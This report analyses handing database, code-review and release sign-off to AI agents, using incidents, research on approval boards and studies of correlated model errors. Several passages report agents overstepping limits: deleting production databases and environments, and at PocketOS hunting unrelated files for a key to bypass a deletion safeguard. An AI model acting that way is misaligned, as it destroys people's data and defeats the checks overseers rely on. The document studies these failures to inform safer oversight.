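SaaStr is the clearest example of an agent letting someone work where database approval had never existed. Without the agent, Lemkin would probably have hired a developer or done without the app. A developer might have asked which database the app was using, but it is hard to say that SaaStr lost a protection it never had.

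Grigorev had been running Terraform for the course platform before that evening and could recognize a bad plan. He lost that check when, by his own account, he handed the job to the agent.

At PocketOS, the agent bypassed a safeguard that Railway had built for people. Someone who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same request directly. This gap existed before agents, and a faulty script could also have deleted a volume that way. But a person with a credential problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and write a deletion request by hand. The dashboard protected customers partly because people tended to use it, so their habits acted as an implicit check.

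So the incidents are poor evidence that replacing an administrator with an agent leads to lost data, but better evidence about which parts of the administrator's job matter. None of the four deletions, including GitLab's, was submitted as a migration for approval, so an agent that reviewed every migration perfectly would not have prevented any of them.

A case from July 2026 comes closer, because a migration tool did the damage. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a "shadow" database for this, a scratch copy that it empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two of the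 tables disappeared altogether because the outdated migration files didn't include them. Part of the data was restored from backups and other sources.

An administrator who read that command would have had a good chance of spotting the live address. But the agent had permission to run commands itself, so nobody would have read it before it ran.

### Larger organizations

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of a large company losing data after it handed its database administrator's approval to an agent. Amazon is the best-known candidate for a related failure, but it denies that AI caused its outages.

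Nolan reports a near miss at CodeRabbit, a code review vendor. David Loker, its vice president of AI, said an assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database. CodeRabbit caught the problem before release, but the company sells this kind of check and so has an interest in reporting that one worked.

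Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. The lost files were video, so the case is relevant to backups and access but not to migration review.

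Broader counts are inconclusive. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev searched more than 7,200 public records up to May 2026 and counted 65 incidents in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources. They found that harmful incidents of all kinds rose sharply from December 2025, as companies adopted coding agents. Adversa AI lists nine cases of destroyed data in fourteen months and thinks perhaps half involved users who had turned off safeguards. The publishers of both counts sell security products. Halamish and Tokarev state that PocketOS lost some data permanently, which contradicts Railway's account, so individual entries in their count need checking.

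Large companies may be keeping quiet. Halamish and Tokarev say that many organizations are reluctant to disclose such incidents. The programmer Sutter says in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people at various companies that agents have deleted production data, though he names none of them. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all had an audience and were free to publish, while a bank employee usually isn't. Large companies may also have had fewer losses, because they kept their administrators or never gave agents the production password. The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

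A company that still has an administrator can learn more from its own systems than from that record. Before the handover, it can time the administrator restoring last night's backup and ask for a list of every person and program that can delete the live database. If only the administrator can do either task, the company's backups would have no owner, like GitLab's in 2017, once an agent took over migration reviews and the administrator moved to other work.

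## Before handing over operations sign-off: what it does

A code reviewer and a database administrator judge what a change contains. The operations engineer who approves a release also judges whether it is a good time to release it. At the online shop, the new column name would have been equally correct on any day, but a mistake would have cost far more at six on the Friday of the yearly sale than on a quiet Tuesday.

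The engineer also knows whether the company could cope if the release failed, and he can postpone it. He has a personal reason to be careful because a failure would wake him.

### What else is happening that day

Very little of this information is in the pull request. Marketing may have booked a television advertisement, another team may be releasing something the same afternoon, or the only person who understands the payment system may be on a plane.

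Google tried to write down some of what operations sign-off covers. Its *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, has a scheduling entry that reads "Hard deadlines, external events, Mondays or Fridays", and another entry covers the effect on other important services. Later questions, in Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, include whether a press release or advertisement will accompany the launch. Some Google products drew as much as 15 times the traffic their teams had first estimated.

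The checklist belonged to launch coordination engineers, a team that audited new products and signed off on their launches. To keep the list from growing too long, Google at one point required a vice president to approve each new question. The team later required a justification for every question, ideally a past launch that had gone badly wrong.

An agent can work through a checklist like this if it has access to the marketing calendar, the release schedule and the on-call rota. It could then find that the shop's sale opens at six on Friday. The shop's engineer knew what last year's sale did to the orders table because he had been on call, but an agent could find that out only if someone had written it down.

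Google's coordinators also passed information between teams, since a complicated launch could involve more than half a dozen teams in different time zones. This contact can catch problems that nobody set out to check for. When the shop's engineer calls the warehouse to ask whether Friday is convenient, the warehouse staff learn that a release is coming and may mention the shipping labels. If an agent instead finds the date free in a calendar, it has no reason to call, and the labels may not come up.

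### Google's readiness review

The best-known published model for deciding whether a service is ready is Google's Production Readiness Review. At Google, site reliability engineers (SREs) are engineers with software skills who run important services. Before an SRE team accepts responsibility for a service, one to three of its members review it, as Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes:

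1. The reviewers and the developers agree on a reliability target and a plan for the review.
2. The reviewers study the design and recent incidents, and go through a checklist written for that service. One question is whether an update reaches an unreasonably large part of the system at once. Another is whether the team monitors every failure that users can see, with suitable alerts.
3. Both teams fix the shortcomings, starting with those that matter most for reliability.
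4. The reviewers train the rest of the SRE team, partly through practical exercises.
5. The SRE team takes over step by step, while the developers stay available to advise.

This typically took two or three SREs two or three quarters. Google later created standard components with built-in monitoring and traffic control, which usually cut the work to one SRE for one quarter.

The review covers a whole service, so it isn't a model for approving each release. But it helps explain how people can sign off on a single release quickly, because they have already spent months learning how the service fails. A company that copies the quick approval without the long review gets much less protection.

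An agent could probably do much of the second step, which is mostly reading code, settings and incident reports. The fourth step is harder to hand over because its purpose is to prepare people to run the service. If an agent does the whole review, the company will have a thorough report, but its on-call team will not have practised running the service.

These descriptions come from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*. Beyer, Jones and colleagues have since rewritten the book completely, partly to cover AI, so Google may work differently now.

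### Authority to delay, and a reason to use it

An engineer who sees a problem with releasing on Friday also needs the power to postpone the release. Ben Treynor Sloss, who built Google's SRE organization, describes the usual conflict in an interview (Murphy and Treynor Sloss, *In Conversation*). Developers want to launch features, while the operations team wants to make sure nothing will "blow up on their watch". He considers the authority to say no crucial and bases it on a number both sides accept in advance.

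That number is the error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period. In an example from Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service that should answer 99.9% of requests correctly and receives a million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors. Once the service exceeds its budget, all releases except urgent fixes and security patches stop until it is back within its target. If the teams disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

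Treynor Sloss likes this system because SREs no longer have to guess the risk of a release, which the developers know much more about. It should also work well after a handover, since a simple program can count errors and block releases.

But an error budget measures failures that have already happened. If the shop's site had run smoothly for four weeks, almost all of the budget would remain on the evening of the sale, and the policy would allow the rename. Someone would still have to postpone it, or have already written a rule against making such a change that evening.

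The engineer's personal stake makes him more likely to speak up. Treynor Sloss used a stronger version of this incentive on developers. He told them that if they built a system that was miserable to run, his engineers could leave it and the developers would have to run it themselves.

The evidence for this effect comes from the experience of people who have run very large systems. None of these works measured whether approvers who are on call let fewer harmful changes through. Someone who suffers from every failed release and gains nothing from a successful one will also tend to delay releases too much, and Treynor Sloss mentions the long checklists that operations teams impose on developers.

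An agent won't be woken at night if a change it approved fails, so it lacks that incentive to be careful. A company can keep the incentive by putting the developer who requested the change on call for it, as many already do. This works less well if agents write and release changes that the developer hasn't read, because the developer then can't explain what was released.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

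Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No AI was involved. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

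Knight was updating its order router, the program that sends orders to the exchanges, for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began that day. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would keep trading indefinitely if anything switched it on.

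The router ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second check.

- From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
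- The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and went on sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled.
- Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the router, so trading continued.
- While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

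The 212 customer orders that reached Power Peg produced 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average pace, the position would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. The final loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

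The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have prevented all this. It had the benefit of hindsight, but comparing eight servers would have taken little effort. The comparison is also better suited to a script, since a person might get bored and skip a server. The missed server is therefore a good argument for a second check, but not for having a person do it.

What happened after 9:30 has more to do with sign-off. Knight's technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. An operations engineer with clear authority to stop the router could have prevented most of the loss. Even so, Treynor Sloss says people typically take at least two minutes to respond to a failure. At Knight's average rate of loss, two minutes would have cost about $20 million.

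Two common safeguards also failed. The staged installation did not reveal the problem, presumably because no orders with the flag arrived until the exchange's scheme began. Going back to the previous version made matters worse because that version contained the fault. Whoever signs off on a release should know whether it can be reversed and exactly what would be running after the reversal.

### Approval by outside boards

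After an accident like Knight's, many companies add another approval. In large organizations, it often comes from a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who usually haven't worked on the changes they consider. Research gives little support to this kind of approval.

The best-known results come from DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google. Its researchers ask people who work in technology how often their team releases, how long a change takes to reach production, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes cause an incident, a rollback or an urgent fix. That share is called the change failure rate.

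The 2018 book *Accelerate* used this research to compare four arrangements. According to its chapter *Management Practices for Software*, teams that needed an outside manager or board to approve every change did worse on the first three measures, and their change failure rate was no better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference. Teams that relied on peer review or had no approval process performed better.

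DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) looked at boards and senior managers who approve significant changes. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and DORA found no evidence that it went with lower failure rates. The analysis also supported a possible explanation: extra approvals slow releases down, so teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. (One sentence in the report links heavy approval to lower failure rates in earlier research, but it contradicts the surrounding text and is probably a slip.)

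These results have limits. People reported their own team's performance, and DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. DORA surveyed them only once, so it can't rule out that some companies set up a board because their releases kept failing. Respondents also chose their failure rate from six broad bands, the lowest being 0% to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 12% to 4% would have left its company in the same band.

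For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected nothing all year. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without a board. Even a board that rejected nothing may have frightened teams into preparing properly. But the FCA doubted that boards provided much assurance and suggested that many acted more like "flight control".

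Both bodies of research are evidence against approval by people who are far from the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that these approvers may not understand the change's implications, and that waiting for them makes batches bigger. Neither objection applies to an engineer who runs the shop's site and can answer the same afternoon. DORA recommends that a teammate approve each change, but it still sees a use for boards in keeping teams informed and coordinating their work. The FCA found fewer incidents at firms that drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge.

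*The New Change Management*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, describes a similar pattern. Good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

The research is weaker evidence for peer approval. Teams with no approval process also performed well, so we can't tell from the survey how many failures peer review prevented.

An agent would remove the delay that boards cause, and perhaps the large batches too. But if it receives only the request form that the board used to receive, it will have as little information about the change as the board did.

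### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

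AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The newspaper reported that a change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected.

AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't said who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by agents.

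This was a much smaller event than the AWS outage of October 2025. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) attributes that outage to a defect in automated management of internet addresses, not to AI-written code.

### Amazon, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Figures for two of them come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarizes.

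On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to it. On 5 March, the site and app went down for nearly six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. According to the documents, someone had released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

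Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes his briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius". The newspaper later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

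Business Insider then reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. For each change, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

Amazon disputed much of the coverage of both episodes:

| Point | What the press reported | What Amazon says |
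|---|---|---|
| December: cause | The agent decided to delete the environment (The Decoder) | User error. A misconfigured role was to blame, and the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
| December: scale | A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours | A brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries (Amazon) |
| A second AWS incident | Engineers let Amazon's Q Developer tool resolve an issue without intervention | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |
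| March: role of AI | AI-assisted changes contributed to a series of outages (Financial Times) | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code (Amazon) |
| March: senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need it for AI-assisted changes | They do not (Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*) |
| March: two-person review | It applies to changes to about 335 systems for 90 days (NDTV) | There are no new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools" |
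| Job cuts | Engineers said that cuts had led to more urgent incidents | Cuts did not cause the increase in outages |

Amazon and the newspaper agree that a misconfigured role gave too much access in December and that Amazon then made peer review mandatory. Their explanations are also mostly compatible, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent reportedly chose to carry it out. As Amazon says, a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role. But Amazon's remedy was to have a second person check, which suggests that a missing sign-off was part of the problem.

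It is less clear what Amazon denies about the second incident. The company had earlier said that the incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which doesn't mean that nothing happened.

The reports of a two-person review probably don't contradict Amazon's denial either. Business Insider described a rule for every change to certain systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, while Amazon denied having a rule aimed at engineers who use AI. The reports about senior sign-off do directly contradict the denial, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

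The outage on 5 March may matter most to anyone deciding about a handover. It led to the loss of about fifty times as many orders as the one on 2 March, and the reported cause was a skipped approval process. Nobody has publicly shown that an agent was involved. The case therefore supports having an approval step that people can't bypass, but it doesn't show who or what should give the approval.

In the incident that Amazon does connect with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who had recently worked on that system would have had a fair chance of noticing the error, but an approving agent that relied on the same wiki might well have agreed with the advice.

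There don't seem to be any public results from the 90-day reset, so we can't tell whether having two reviewers reduced the number of outages. By the autumn, Amazon was telling engineers that outcomes matter more than tools. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced this in a revised job guideline, and *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports the same change.

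### What to ask before the handover

A company can find out what its own sign-off contributes by asking the operations engineer about every release he postponed or altered in the past year, and writing down what he knew and where he learned it. The company can give an agent access to a source such as the marketing calendar, but if the engineer knew something because he was on call last time, someone needs to record what happened then, or the company needs to keep asking him.

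The list will be incomplete because people forget informal conversations, such as one that led a developer to move a release to Monday. If the list is empty, the engineer may have been approving everything, like some of the boards in the FCA's review, or developers may have learned not to propose Friday releases. Asking a few developers should show which explanation is right.

The company should also ask who may stop a release that is going wrong, and when they should do it. If everyone names the engineer who is about to give up the role, the company needs to give that authority to someone else before he does.

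## Working out how much protection several checks give together

A harmful change reaches customers only if every check misses it. A team that knows what each of its approvals protects against still has to work out how much protection they give together, which depends on whether they tend to miss the same changes.

### Slices with holes

The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, the slices are a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. The holes are weaknesses in each barrier, which open, close and move, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up.

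The holes come from two kinds of failure, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. Active failures are mistakes or violations by front-line workers, as when the GitLab engineer erased the wrong database. Latent failures are existing flaws in management decisions or design, such as GitLab's untested backups. A handover can add a latent failure, because a task the old approver did may go undone for months before anyone notices.

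Reason's model helps explain why accidents usually have several causes, but nobody can use it to predict how often the holes will line up. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to the model's assumption that failures are random. They also criticize the habit of multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components, getting a tiny number and then ignoring the risk. The multiplication is still worth doing once, to see what a company must assume before it can trust the answer.

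### A hundred harmful changes

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over several years, developers at the online shop propose 100 harmful changes, which have to get past three checks. The automated tests miss 30% of them, the code reviewer 40% and the database administrator 50%.

Suppose first that the checks are independent, so that a change that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next:

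1. The tests miss 30 of the 100 changes.
2. The reviewer misses 40% of those 30, which leaves 12.
3. The administrator misses half of those 12, which leaves 6.

This is the same as multiplying 0.3 by 0.4 by 0.5 to get 0.06, so three mediocre checks together have stopped 94 out of 100 harmful changes.

Now suppose that none of the three checks can catch 20 of the 100 changes, perhaps because they break services that no test covers and nobody at the shop remembers. Each check's overall miss rate stays the same, so a manager who measured the checks one at a time would see no difference.

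1. The tests still miss 30 changes. As 20 of these are the invisible ones, the tests miss 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%.
2. The reviewer misses 40, so 20 of the other 80, or 25%.
3. The administrator misses 50, so 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%.
4. If the checks are independent for those 80 changes, the number that get past all three is 80 × 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.375, or about 0.9.
5. Adding the 20 invisible changes gives about 21.

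The shop then spends a lot of money on better checks and gets every miss rate down to 22%. If the checks were independent, 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 would leave about 1 harmful change in 100. But if all three still miss the same 20, each misses only 2 of the other 80, or 2.5%, and almost none of those 80 get past all three. The 20 still reach customers, so cutting the average miss rate from 40% to 22% lowers the total only from 21 to 20.

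It would have done better to keep the old checks and add a poor one that worked differently. A fourth check that missed half of all harmful changes, regardless of what the other checks had missed, would stop about half of the 21.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Harmful changes that get through if all checks are independent | The same if 20 are invisible to the original three |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks, missing 30%, 40% and 50% | 6 | 21 |
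| The same three, each improved to 22% | 1 | 20 |
| The original three and a different fourth, missing 50% | 3 | 10 |
| The original three without the administrator | 12 | 22 or 23 |

The three miss rates alone don't determine how many bad changes get through. The number can range from zero, if all three checks never miss the same change, to 30, if the reviewer and the administrator both miss everything that the tests miss.

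### Common causes

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they share a weakness. The weakness can be physical, as at PocketOS, where the cloud provider kept the company's backups with the disk they were meant to protect. It can also be organizational, as at GitLab, where the backups failed for unrelated technical reasons but no one was responsible for any of them.

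A handover to agents can unintentionally give several checks a common cause of failure. At the shop, the developer, the reviewer and the administrator had held different jobs before and remembered different accidents. Suppose one agent now writes the change and its tests, and a second agent reviews both. If they can read only the shop's own repository, neither can know that a warehouse service in another repository uses the old column name. Buying the second agent from a different company wouldn't help, because it still couldn't see the other repository.

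### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic test of independence came from software. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make programs very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, would work extremely well if the versions failed independently.

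John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

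That produced 27 programs, which the researchers ran on a million random inputs and compared with a trusted version. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. The paper's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

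The programmers had not copied from one another, as far as anyone knows. Every common fault the researchers had found by then involved programs from both universities. In one case, the programs had to use an angle to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove individual slips and leave common misunderstandings behind.

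Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, mainly for using students and a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA study of 20 programs whose failures also weren't independent, even though the programs were written by a process close to the one the critics recommended. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to prevent shared failures.

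The experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines. The experimenters cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and said that it didn't make the method useless. According to figures in their reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority of three programs failed on about 40. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, a majority of three would have failed on only about one input in a million.

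*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. When these programs were tested on a million inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

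Most of the shared failures seem to come from one geometry mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a flat triangle. Programs in all three languages and from most of the agent systems made this mistake. Voting still helped, as it did with the students. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, partly because 27 of the 48 programs never failed and could outvote a faulty one.

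### Errors that language models share

Companies often have another language model check an agent's work because they expect it to make different mistakes. Its mistakes do differ, but less than one might hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might well have chosen them too. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. Choosing the two best models on the market therefore tends to increase the overlap in their errors.

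Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, which of two answers to a question was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If each judge misses 8 cases in 100, two independent judges would both miss 0.64 (8% of 8). At 7.7 times that rate, both would miss about 5, so adding a second judge would reduce the misses only from 8 to about 5.

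Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to express such overlap as a number of independent votes. If a panel has k judges and the average correlation between their errors is r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the panel is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli's nine models came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391. Nine divided by (1 + 8 × 0.391) is 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02%.

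The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. People often disagree about this, and Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. By a rougher estimate, panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. Kohli warns that the models' errors may overlap to a different degree in code review.

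Three studies come closer to code:

- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among programs achieved 43% to 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% if one model had written them all. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. If this also holds for reviewing, a company that tells one model to act as a security expert and then as a database expert is getting much less than two opinions.
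- *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) ran five models as code reviewers on 150 samples. In 55 samples, all five found something, and in 19, or 13%, none did. Adding a second model to the first mostly added false alarms.
- Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code, that one model had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%.

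Song's result is the most encouraging for a company that wants agents to check agents, but it is also the least well supported. Two reviews by the other model did about as well as one review by each model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the planted errors.

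How a company handles disagreement between its reviewers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote rejected a correct answer. For approvals, this is a reason to let a single objection hold up a change until someone has looked at it. That would cause more false alarms, and people who see too many false alarms stop reading them.

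Checks of different kinds probably overlap less. In 20 code repositories, *PROBE* (2026) found that frontier coding agents find different bugs from the ones that human maintainers fix, although maintainers may know of many bugs they never fix. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which the errors in tests written by language models were tightly clustered, while people's errors were widely spread. The security company Snyk reports in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) that language models found different security flaws from static analysis, which examines code by fixed rules without running it. Snyk sells static analysis and used its own tool's findings as the standard, so others need to confirm the result. It is plausible, though, because a rule-based program doesn't learn mistakes from the text used to train language models.

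Hossain and colleagues found that even weak models can help if they make different mistakes. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five much weaker ones raised this to 3.8. But on one of the two test sets, a vote among only the three best models was still more accurate.

### Why some accidents are "normal"

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems, adding checks would not make the remaining risk small enough. He developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. By "normal" he meant that an accident follows from the way the system is built, not that it is frequent. Sooner or later one will happen even if everyone does a reasonable job.

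Perrow's theory applies to systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of work, whether intended or not. According to *Normal Accidents*, a summary on the patient-safety website PSNet, no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow defined as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in *When accidents are normal*). Once a process has started, it continues, and there is little time to intervene.

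A modern release pipeline is complex in this sense. The shop's checkout, its warehouse labels and the finance department's evening report are unrelated on an organization chart, but they all use the orders table. The rename could have broken the labels directly and the checkout indirectly, through the report. At Knight Capital, a reused setting switched on a trading function that the firm had long abandoned.

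Coupling varies more. A pipeline is tightly coupled if it installs every merged change on all servers within minutes, and a shared database usually makes the coupling tighter. But software teams, unlike nuclear plant operators, can loosen it by releasing to 1% of customers first or by postponing the release. Perrow's pessimism therefore seems too strong for most code releases, but about right for deleting a database or for a program that sends 1,500 trades a second.

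Handing approval to an agent can tighten the coupling. When a change waits four hours for a colleague's approval, the author may think of a problem, or another team may see the proposal and object. An agent that approves it in two minutes removes this unplanned slack. Waiting also leads to the bigger batches that DORA warns about, but a short delay for irreversible changes would keep some of the benefit without slowing other changes.

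According to Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents*, Perrow also argued that typical safety precautions add complexity and so may create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Knight Capital spread a fault from one server to all eight by returning to the previous version of its software, a standard precaution.

### Organizations that rarely have accidents

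A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some dangerous organizations have so few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which became known as high-reliability organizations. These organizations are complex and often short of time, so on Perrow's theory they should have had serious accidents more often than they did.

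The researchers attributed the good record to how people worked. Staff trained constantly and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Several people watched the same operation and talked to one another during it. When work became hectic, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

This is good evidence that complex work can be much safer than its structure suggests. It doesn't refute Perrow, because an organization with no disaster so far may still have one, and choosing organizations for their good records makes such work look safer than it is. Critics also doubt that the examples are as tightly coupled as they look. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that one delay doesn't lead to a collision, and a plane approaching an aircraft carrier can circle and try the landing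 again.

The two schools disagree about whether good organization can make up for a dangerous design. For an ordinary software company, it matters more that they point to different losses when agents take over checks. Someone who follows Perrow would look at whether the agent has made the pipeline faster and harder to interrupt, while someone who follows the Berkeley group would ask whether people still talk to one another about changes. The overlapping checks that the Berkeley researchers admired were done by people who could hear each other's doubts. Three agents that each return "approved" to a release system provide three checks without that conversation, unless somebody has arranged for one agent's doubts to reach the next agent or a person.

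### When an extra check backfires

After the attacks of September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons, and each has a counterpart in software.

Each added check makes the system more complex and creates more ways for one failure to defeat the other checks. An extra guard may be working for the thieves, and he knows where the other guards are. Likewise, every additional approver, whether a person or an agent, has an account that an attacker could take over.

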